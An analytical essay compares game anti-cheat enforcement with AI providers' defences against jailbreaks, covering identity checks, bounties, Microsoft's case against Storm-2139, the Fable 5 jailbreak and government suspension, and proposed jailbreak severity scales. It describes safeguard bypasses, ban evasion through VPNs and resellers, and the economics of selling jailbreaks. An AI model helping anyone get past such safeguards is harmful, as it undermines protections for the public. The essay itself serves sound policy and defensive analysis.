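An identity check collects sensitive data about many people to stop a few. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, holds users' documents and selfies, and Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worried about what would happen to their data. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office had warned against concentrating such data with vendors.

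The worry is reasonable. In 2025 a breach connected to Mixpanel, an analytics company, exposed names, emails and device details of OpenAI customers. If a face scan leaks, the user can't change their face the way they would change a password. Criminals could also use leaked documents to pass other companies' checks, which would lower the price of new accounts when the checks are supposed to raise it.

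Some honest users can't pass these checks. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it turns away anyone under 18, so a talented 17-year-old who finds flaws for reward money gets the same refusals as a criminal. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs. A small testing firm without an established accreditation can get Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old and two of its testers hold recognised certificates. Each rule is sensible, but together they favour people from rich countries and established companies.

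Wrongful bans also do more harm when accounts are harder to replace. A person wrongly banned from a free service can open another account in minutes, but someone banned under their own identity may only be able to return by appealing. Anthropic overturned about one ban for every nine appeals in the first half of 2026, compared with one for every 31 in the previous half-year. Either it made more mistakes or it reviewed appeals more generously. OpenAI once removed approved Daybreak Blue users because of its own technical error and made them reapply with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. A provider that makes accounts harder to replace should therefore spend more on appeals too.

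Anonymity matters to people who have done nothing wrong. A worker who suspects their employer of a crime, or someone with an embarrassing illness, may not ask about it if the model knows their name. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the rules that make banks identify their customers, and observes that offensive security research can no longer come from an anonymous account. Security researchers sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as when a company threatens to sue them over a flaw they found.

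The best answer to these objections is to check identities only where an ability is dangerous and few people need it. A provider can reasonably ask a biologist who wants help with dangerous pathogens for a name and an employer. Asking everyone who wants help with an essay would put far more personal data at risk, and many people who misuse ordinary accounts would get around the check by stealing an account.

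### Providers that don't check

A person who doesn't want to show a passport can also switch to another provider. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's February 2026 report found that such groups use different models at different stages of their work. Losing one account or provider interrupts part of the work, and the group may already have a substitute.

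Location rules have the same weakness as in Valorant. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the people behind the accounts had used VPNs. Resellers make evasion even easier, because their customers never deal with the provider and so don't have to prove anything to it. Anthropic's security programme prohibits members from serving outside customers without separate approval, but that is unlikely to stop a reseller who is already breaking the rules by using fraudulent accounts.

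How much displacement matters depends on what the other provider offers. Someone who wants propaganda or scam messages can get them from almost any model, so an identity check at one company mainly protects that company. Someone who wants the hacking ability of a restricted model may find no substitute for some months, until an open-weight model catches up. Providers could make it harder for banned customers to switch by telling one another about them, and Anthropic already shares technical signs of campaigns to copy its models with other AI companies and cloud providers. But if providers shared identities too, one company's mistaken ban could shut an innocent person out of all of them.

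## Lawsuits, arrests and bounties

Bans and identity checks affect the people who use a bypass. A company can also target the people who make it, which could be more efficient because one cheat developer may supply hundreds of customers. Game companies have mostly tried this with lawsuits. AI companies have relied more on bounties, which are rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

### The law that stopped Glider

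Blizzard first wrote to MDY, the maker of the World of Warcraft bot Glider, in August 2006. In October its lawyer went to Michael Donnelly's home and threatened to sue unless MDY stopped selling the bot and handed over all its profits. MDY immediately asked a court to declare Glider legal, and Blizzard countersued. In April 2009 the court entered a $6.5 million judgment against MDY and Donnelly and banned them from distributing Glider. They appealed, but failed to get the ban suspended during the appeal.

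The appeals court overturned most of that judgment in December 2010. It held that people who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It sent back for trial Blizzard's claim that MDY had wrongly interfered with those contracts. The only finding against MDY that it upheld was under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids selling technology designed or marketed to get around measures that control access to copyrighted works.

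Callahan, who wrote the opinion, divided the game into its code, its individual sounds and images, and the live world players see when connected to Blizzard's servers. The code, sounds and images were on each player's hard drive, where anyone could open them. But Blizzard's detection program, Warden, scanned players' computers before letting them into the live world, so selling a way past Warden was illegal. The law required only that Warden provide some control over access, not that it be hard to bypass. An anti-cheat program can therefore give a company grounds to sue even when cheaters regularly evade it.

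The appeals court upheld both the DMCA claim and the ban on Glider that rested on it. Collins and colleagues evidently missed this case, since they wrote in 2024 that they could find no record of a successful case against cheat sellers under laws of this kind.

Cheat sellers may still have a defence. In *Legal hacks to eliminate cheating in games*, Velzen and Lee point to an exception for people who bypass a protection so that their own program can work with another. MDY could not raise this defence for procedural reasons, and it had not been tested in a case about cheats when Velzen and Lee wrote. They think a seller who advertises a cheat as undetectable would struggle to use the exception.

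### Judgments against sellers abroad

The German company Bossland sold a later World of Warcraft bot, Honorbuddy. When Blizzard sued in California, Bossland challenged the court's jurisdiction, lost that challenge, and stopped defending itself. *Do Cheaters Ever Win?* describes this as a strategy to avoid disclosing its revenue and leave Blizzard with a judgment it could not enforce in Germany. Bossland had counted 118,939 downloads in the United States since July 2013. Blizzard asked for the legal minimum of $200 each for 42,818 of them, and TorrentFreak (2017) reports that the court awarded the full $8,563,600. With legal fees and other costs, Carter's judgment in *Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. v. Bossland GMBH et al* came to $8.74 million.

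Later in 2017, Bossland stopped selling Honorbuddy and let existing customers use it until the end of the year, according to PCGamesN. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the American judgment. But Beckendorf (2017) reports in *Supreme Court rules on illegal sale of bot software* that Germany's highest civil court had banned Bossland from selling its World of Warcraft bots that January. The German ruling is at least as likely a cause, because Bossland could ignore a court in California more easily than one in its own country.

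Bans had hurt the company too. PC Gamer's *World of Warcraft bot factory gives up after massive Blizzard banhammering* reports that Bossland shut down Honorbuddy's login system in 2015, after Blizzard closed more than 100,000 accounts. The shutdown was temporary, but Mein-MMO's *WoW* reports that the company later cancelled customers' "lifetime" subscriptions and asked them to buy new ones, which suggests it needed money. The bans alone had not ended sales, but they probably left Bossland less able to keep fighting in court.

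EngineOwning, which sold cheats for Call of Duty, had less to fear. Activision, the game's publisher, sued it in January 2022, and the defendants stopped responding in mid-2023. *Activision Publishing, Inc. v. EngineOwning UG, et al* (2024), an order of the US District Court for the Central District of California, awarded Activision $200 for each of an estimated 72,328 American downloads. The total, $14,465,600, equals four to 25 years of the shop's revenue, as estimated with the Birmingham team's formula. The court also ordered EngineOwning to hand over its web address.

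EngineOwning said it would keep selling cheats, according to PC Gamer's *Activision wins $14.5 million in lawsuit against Call of Duty cheat maker*. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have driven customers away either. In autumn 2023, more than a year and a half after Activision sued, EngineOwning had over twice as many visitors as any other cheat shop whose traffic Collins and colleagues published.

### Bungie and the shops that dropped one game

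Bungie sued several shops that sold cheats for its shooter Destiny 2. It won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats and also won against Veteran Cheats and Ring-1. Collins and colleagues found that by 2024 only Ring-1 still sold a Destiny 2 cheat, but every shop Bungie had sued was still selling cheats for other games. The lawsuits were a considerable success for Bungie, but for players as a whole they mostly moved the problem to games whose publishers had not sued.

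One of those shops, AimJunkies, fought Bungie for four years. A judge initially dismissed Bungie's copyright claim, and Collins and colleagues count the case as a loss for Bungie. But in May 2024 it became the first case of its kind to reach a jury, which found that AimJunkies and the people behind it had infringed Bungie's copyright. The jury awarded Bungie only the $63,210 in profit that the defendants had made from the cheat. In a separate arbitration, Bungie won almost $4.4 million.

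AimJunkies appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2025. TorrentFreak's *Bungie's Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation* reports that AimJunkies' website was offline by then, so the shop had probably stopped selling cheats for other games too. The jury's $63,210 award alone would hardly have shut it down. AimJunkies took in between $19,000 and $110,000 a month in 2023, by the Birmingham team's formula, so the award was less than four months' revenue. The arbitration award was about 70 times as large as the jury's.

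### Letters, resellers and new names

Most sellers never go to court. Activision sends them cease-and-desist letters, which threaten a lawsuit if they don't stop. By May 2025 it had shut down five cheat makers and disrupted more than 150 resellers, according to *'Call of Duty' Maker Goes to War with 'Parasitic' Cheat Developers* (2025). TechSpot (2026) reports that by August 2026 the totals had risen to more than 30 sellers shut down and 375 resellers disrupted. The increase shows that Activision had become more active, but the totals don't include how many sellers remained or had reopened under a new name.

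A letter costs far less than a lawsuit, and some recipients obey quickly. In August 2026 Activision filmed its representative delivering one to a seller at his home in Ohio. The seller paused sales of Call of Duty cheats, though his site also listed cheats for other companies' games. Hitmarker describes four other sellers who dropped cheats for Activision's games in one week, some of whom planned to keep selling cheats for other games.

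Activision's latest lawsuit shows that a promise to stop may mean little. According to the complaint, as reported in Aftermath's *Activision Blizzard Tattled To Hack Maker's Mom*, two developers, one of them a minor, sold a Call of Duty cheat named Devware. Activision sent letters and phoned one developer's mother in June 2024, and he closed Devware soon afterwards. The company alleges that the pair only pretended to sell the business and returned with nearly the same cheat, called Zenith. It says they have sold more than 28,000 Zenith licences since September 2025.

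The table shows how long it took to remove each product and what cheaters could use instead.

| Product | Time from first legal step to end of sales | What remained on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | 2 years 8 months | Honorbuddy, by about 2011 |
| Honorbuddy | About 6 years | Bossland's bots for other companies' games |
| AimJunkies' Destiny 2 cheat | 3 years at most | Ring-1's Destiny 2 cheat |
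| EngineOwning's cheats | Still on sale after more than 2 years | The same cheats |
| Devware | A few months | Zenith, allegedly from the same developers |

Legal action permanently removed some products, but there is no sign that it left any game without cheats for long. Blizzard's ban on Glider took effect in 2009, and by about 2011 the company was in a dispute with Bossland. That leaves a gap of at most about two years, and other bots may have been on sale throughout. More than two years after Honorbuddy closed, Blizzard was still banning tens of thousands of World of Warcraft accounts in a month, mostly for automated play.

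Five or six cases are too few to establish a rule, but whether a seller stopped seems to have depended mainly on whether a court in their own country could act against them. Donnelly and the man in Ohio lived in the United States, and Bossland lost in its own country. EngineOwning had only an American judgment against it. The size of the award was a poor guide, since the largest one in these cases was ignored.

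### Cheats that only change values in memory

Suing over some kinds of cheat has become harder in Europe. Sony sued Datel, whose products let players of a PlayStation Portable racing game use options Sony had not yet made available to them. The cheat changed only the values the running game stored in memory, not the game's code.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/23* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the EU directive on computer programs protects a program's code, but not the values a running program stores in memory, unless someone could use them to recreate the program. Germany's highest civil court then ruled against Sony in July 2025. A wallhack that only reads opponents' positions from memory would presumably be at least as safe under the directive.

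Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* argues that game companies still have other legal options. Writing a cheat usually requires taking the game apart, and a German court ruled against a bot maker partly because this work also involved the game's pictures and sound. The Sony decision therefore closes one legal route, but sellers in Germany still face some risk. The decision had little direct effect on the supply of cheats, because Sony stopped selling the console in 2014.

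### Arrests in South Korea and China

In June 2017, South Korea made it a crime to create or distribute cheats. The statute, as quoted by Daeryun Law, sets a penalty of up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $50,000, according to Kotaku's *Game Hacks Are Illegal In South Korea*). The law doesn't punish players who only use a cheat, but KOCCA's *Legislation Introduced to Penalize 'Game Hack' Users* describes a bill that would.

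The fine alone would hardly deter a successful seller. Someone who earned $360,000 a year from cheats and had a 5% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine would expect to pay $2,500 a year, or 0.7% of income. Prison is a much stronger threat, but only to people the Korean police can arrest. Collins and colleagues left Korean and Chinese shops out of their survey, partly because the law there is different, so their data can't show whether criminal penalties reduce the number of sellers.

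China has gone furthest. In 2018 police working with the game company Tencent arrested about 120 people over cheating in the shooter PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, according to Gizmodo. In 2021 police in Kunshan arrested ten people behind what Tencent called the world's largest cheating operation. Android Central's *PUBG Mobile cheat-makers were raking in millions* reports that customers knew it as Cheat Ninja. They paid from $10 a day to $200 a month. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tencent helps bust "world's biggest" cheating operation* puts the operation's revenue at $76 million. Police destroyed 17 cheats and seized assets worth $46 million, including sports cars the developers had bought with their profits.

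The $76 million revenue figure is uncertain. PC Gamer's *'World's largest' hacks distributor brought down by police in China* says the group earned about $10,000 a day. At that rate, it would have needed almost 21 years to take in $76 million, so at least one figure is wrong or covers only part of the business. But even if the revenue was much lower, police seized assets, while the American courts could only order payment, and the cheat developers could not reopen under another name while in custody.

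The raid therefore hurt this supplier more than any of the lawsuits hurt the suppliers they targeted. Its effect on the wider market is less clear. Despite the arrests in 2018, a business of this size was operating three years later, and Riot still reports many cheaters in China. There might be more sellers without the arrests, but nobody has published figures from before and after them that would show this.

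### Microsoft and the stolen keys

The closest equivalent in AI is a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name. Microsoft accused them of stealing its customers' API keys and using them to sell access to OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's cloud service. The group also supplied software that helped buyers get past the safeguards, and the buyers made abusive pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued under the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. Activision had used both laws against EngineOwning.

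The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139. The four were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft describes Storm-2139 as divided into people who wrote the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them. The trade in game cheats is similarly divided into developers, resellers and customers. Unlike cheat sellers, though, Storm-2139 depended on the provider, and Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys without waiting for a judge. According to Microsoft, members began to blame one another after the seizure, and some posted personal details about the company's lawyers online.

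The seizure and the cancelled keys probably interrupted this service. Microsoft's announcements gave no before-and-after figures, so they don't show how many customers found another supplier. The wider trade in stolen access continued, since hackers were increasingly targeting AI accounts in 2026.

### Jailbreaking from one's own account

The case against Storm-2139 depended heavily on the stolen keys. Jailbreaking a model from one's own account is much less clearly illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it in their terms of use, so they can close the account and might sue for breach of contract. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the law against computer intrusion. People entitled to use a computer system don't break that law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose.

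Someone who returns after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In the EngineOwning case, the judge accepted that helping banned players return to a game could violate the same law, though nobody appeared to argue the other side.

The DMCA is also an awkward fit for jailbreaks. Glider gave its users access to a copyrighted game world while avoiding Blizzard's check on that access. Someone who jailbreaks a model already has permission to use it and gets a new answer, which may not be anyone's copyrighted work. A provider could argue that the model itself is the protected work, but no court has settled whether publishing a prompt would then count as trafficking in a tool for bypassing its protection.

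This uncertainty affects researchers too. A 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or close their accounts for it. More than 300 people signed an accompanying letter. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a DMCA exemption for such research, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over accounts. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether testing a model for bias or dangerous answers always counts as security research.

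Legal threats are likely to deter university researchers, who would probably have reported a jailbreak to the provider, more than anonymous forum users. The researchers have their reputations, jobs and savings to lose, while the forum users have much less to fear. If the threats silence only the researchers, the provider learns about fewer jailbreaks while attackers still have just as many. Even a successful lawsuit can't remove every copy of a working prompt once someone has posted it.

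### What the companies pay

A bounty gives people who find flaws a reason to report them. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with one universal jailbreak. It offered $10,000 to the first team that did so with several jailbreaks. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's general bounty for software flaws paid up to $100,000 by then, but it excluded jailbreaks.

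A $25,000 bounty is a small sum for a large cheat shop. The Birmingham team estimates that Sky Cheats takes in that much in one to six days, while Perfect Aim, the smallest shop in their published list by estimated revenue, would need three to 16 months. Both shops have to pay for repairs and support out of that revenue, whereas a bounty hunter's work ends with the report. WormGPT, the criminal chatbot, earned about $14,000 a month, so a bounty was worth less than two months of its income.

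The pay looks worse to someone deciding whether to start searching. Participants in Anthropic's newest classifier trial spent a combined 1,736 hours. One $25,000 reward for that much searching would average about $14 an hour. The expert who broke GPT-5.5 in six hours would earn more than $4,000 an hour from the same reward. Bounties of this size should therefore attract a few people who are confident in their skill and others who would have searched for fun.

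### When a finder reports and when they publish

Bounty money matters most to a finder who would otherwise sell the jailbreak. In the earlier example, a criminal group would pay up to $10,000 for a jailbreak that gave it a five-month lead over open-weight models. A $25,000 bounty pays more than one such sale, but the finder could sell the same prompt to three groups for up to $30,000, or keep it secret and rent out access. Selling has risks that reporting doesn't, though, because buyers may leak the prompt or refuse to pay, and the seller may attract the police.

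Paying only the first finder adds some pressure to report quickly, because someone who sells a jailbreak before reporting it may lose the reward to someone else. Once the reward is claimed, though, a person who finds a different jailbreak has no financial reason to report it. A provider that keeps paying for new methods avoids this problem but spends more.

Finders who mainly want recognition are harder to win over, because a confidentiality agreement denies it to them unless the company lets them publish after it has fixed the problem. Pliny the Liberator, for instance, published his GPT-OSS jailbreak despite OpenAI's $500,000 challenge. Some people also object to the safeguards themselves and would not help strengthen them at any price. A bounty limited to biology pays nothing for a jailbreak that works only for cyberattacks.

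Permission to test may matter more to researchers than the reward. A bounty programme sets out what they may test and usually protects them from losing their accounts if they follow its rules. A standing promise to protect good-faith testing would give the same protection to people who find a jailbreak by accident or study a subject that no bounty covers.

How much a bounty reduces supply depends on how many jailbreaks remain to be found. If a model has ten equally obvious ones, fixing one removes a tenth of what an attacker might discover. If it has 1,000, fixing one removes a thousandth, and a $25,000 bounty buys very little unless the fix also stops related jailbreaks. Bounties are therefore worth most when the company uses the report to block a whole method, as rapid response tries to do, and when its other safeguards have already made jailbreaks scarce.

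Neither company has published enough to show whether bounties lead to fewer jailbreaks in public or criminal use. The bounties have clearly bought useful reports, including the ones that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers. Unlike a lawsuit, a bounty can alert a company to a jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm, but only if the finder chooses to report it.

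## How much failure each side can tolerate

In January 2025, Riot was pleased that the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater had fallen back below 1%. Koskinas called such levels "optimal" and told players that they would inevitably meet a cheater. At a rate of 1%, someone who plays 200 ranked games a year has about two spoiled. That is annoying but does little harm, and Riot can now refund some of the lost rating points.

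AI providers can take a similar view of most misuse. If a model writes one scam message that it should have refused, the harm is small and the provider can still close the account. But a single answer that helps someone kill thousands of people would outweigh years of successful refusals. This difference limits the comparison with games more than any other.

### The same 1% in two settings

The harm to expect from an imperfect safeguard is

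expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

The table applies a 1% success rate to two kinds of misuse, with invented figures for the number of attempts and the harm.

| | Minor violations | Attempts at mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 1% |
| Expected successes | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one success | Practically 100% | 4.9% |
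| Harm per success | $50 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $5 billion |

The safeguard works equally well in both columns, but the expected harm from five attempts at mass harm is 10,000 times as large. To reduce that harm to $500,000, the safeguard could let through only one attempt in a million.

The table overstates the harm because not every successful jailbreak leads to the full amount. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill, and might have found the instructions elsewhere. If only one successful jailbreak in 1,000 led to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the expected harm would be $5 million, which is still ten times the harm from a million minor violations.

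Attackers can try more than once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. But real attempts resemble one another, so someone who has failed 20 times may well keep failing, and the provider may close the account before any attempt succeeds.

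Providers also can't easily prove that a safeguard is good enough. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million failed attempts, about 15 times as many as people made in Anthropic's newest classifier trial. Riot can measure changes in its cheating rate, as it did when the rate in Brazil reached 10%. A provider that goes a year without a disaster doesn't know whether its safeguards worked or nobody capable tried to get past them.

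Hacking falls between the two columns. Most answers about software flaws do little harm, and many help defenders, but a few could help someone disable a power grid. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about how serious a single bypass is, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Anthropic says the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 differs in having stronger safeguards, including classifiers that hand risky requests to a weaker model. In the month before the release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Axios noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

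On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

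Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but a source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left the models up.

At 5:21 pm the government sent Anthropic a directive under its export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Nolan describes it as the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

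Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script message Fable 5 about once a minute and recorded the cutoff at 9:59 pm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says AI developers now have to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

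### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) came out the same day. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that it had also reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive. In the demonstration it saw, the jailbroken model found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

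David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass of such a model's safeguards minor.

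The government may also have feared that someone was already using the bypass. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China, though the news site could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped create the Pentagon's first bounty programme, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that there was no real bypass because the model had only done work that defenders need every day. Anthropic chose to show her the report, which calls for some caution, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

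Later tests support her view. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and Moonshot, and all eight succeeded. But the tests don't show what the same method might have produced on harder targets, and Anthropic had an interest in the result.

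*Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's position awkward. The company had described its model as uniquely dangerous, then said that a bypass of its safeguards revealed nothing special. Both statements can be true if the bypass reached only the model's ordinary abilities. But an official who heard about the bypass on Thursday evening could not have known that yet.

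Whether to withdraw a model during an investigation depends on more than how serious the bypass finally proves to be. Withdrawing it makes sense when

chance that the bypass is dangerous × harm per day if it is > cost of a day offline

Suppose each day Fable 5 is offline costs users and the company $30 million, and a dangerous bypass would cause $10 billion of harm a day. Taking the model offline is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is dangerous exceeds 0.3%. On the first day, the chance might reasonably have seemed higher than that. It should have fallen once testers had shown that small, older models could do the same things, and the case for keeping Fable 5 offline should have weakened as a result.

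The blogger thezvi came to a similar conclusion in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks there was no jailbreak, but that the White House needs the power to demand a withdrawal in an emergency and Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence. A short pause was a reasonable request, but nothing made public justified suspending Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

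### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. These included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained its stricter cybersecurity classifier to block the reported technique. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed without making the model worse for defenders. She was half right, since the block works but interferes with some harmless programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre found both extraordinarily strong, which makes the original suspension harder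 to justify.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
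- It will work with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

These promises are broader than the problem that led to them. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, and another Axios source called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed to confirm this when he said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* predicts that such interventions will become more frequent as models improve.

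Little misuse of Fable 5 has come to light since its return. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos model. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

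### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for rating how severe a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in Project Glasswing. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the first detailed draft on 3 July. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

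| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers greatly speed up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

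Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the provider has no quick way to stop it.

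Because the scores are added, a public, easy jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help could get a higher total than a secret one that gives experts a severe new ability against one target. Reviewers can correct this by raising the level, but then the result depends on their judgement, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent. The universal technique that Pliny the Liberator said in July he was withholding would also score low on discoverability while he kept it to himself.

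If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline provided no capability gain, so it would get CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale whatever its other scores. That rating is defensible, since a technique that adds nothing to existing tools probably shouldn't cause an emergency. But someone other than the provider should measure the capability gain, because a provider would otherwise be grading its own failure, and the difference between a score of zero and a score of one could decide whether a government acts.

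The proposal has since gained wider industry support. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria largely match those in Anthropic's draft.

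### What scores for software flaws can and can't offer

These proposals are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes the similarity. Security teams have used CVSS for about two decades to decide which flaws to fix first. Its base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access they need, and how much damage they can do to the system's data and operation.

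A flaw's CVSS score normally stays the same, while a jailbreak's severity falls as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Log4Shell still has its original CVSS score of 10. A jailbreak rating therefore needs a date, and someone has to review it when a new open-weight model comes out.

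The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what the model can do. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates warnings about security flaws, described two jailbreaks that between them worked on chatbots from eight companies. It rated them "of low severity on their own", although few software flaws affect so many suppliers at once. The same techniques would deserve a much higher rating if they worked on a model as capable as Mythos 5.

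CVSS rates how severe a flaw is. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), uses records of past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's draft mixes severity with likelihood, because discoverability and ease of weaponisation affect how soon someone will use a jailbreak. An EPSS for jailbreaks would need providers to share data on which ones they see in their traffic. It would help little with attempts at mass harm, which are too rare to predict from past cases.

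0DIN's earlier *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is also modelled on CVSS and scores jailbreak techniques by how well they work across models and topics. Such scores are useful only if people report the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and lets finders warn other companies too. But the programme pays nothing and accepts only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity.

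### Whether any bypass is a failure

Sacks's argument is strong when a developer considers the unrestricted version of its model too dangerous for the public, because only the safeguards separate customers from that version. If one group of researchers gets past them within two days, others may have done so without telling anyone. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, made much the same complaint, observing that Anthropic's restriction on cyberattacks had lasted less than a week. On this view, a provider that can't stop people from bypassing its safeguards should not release the model.

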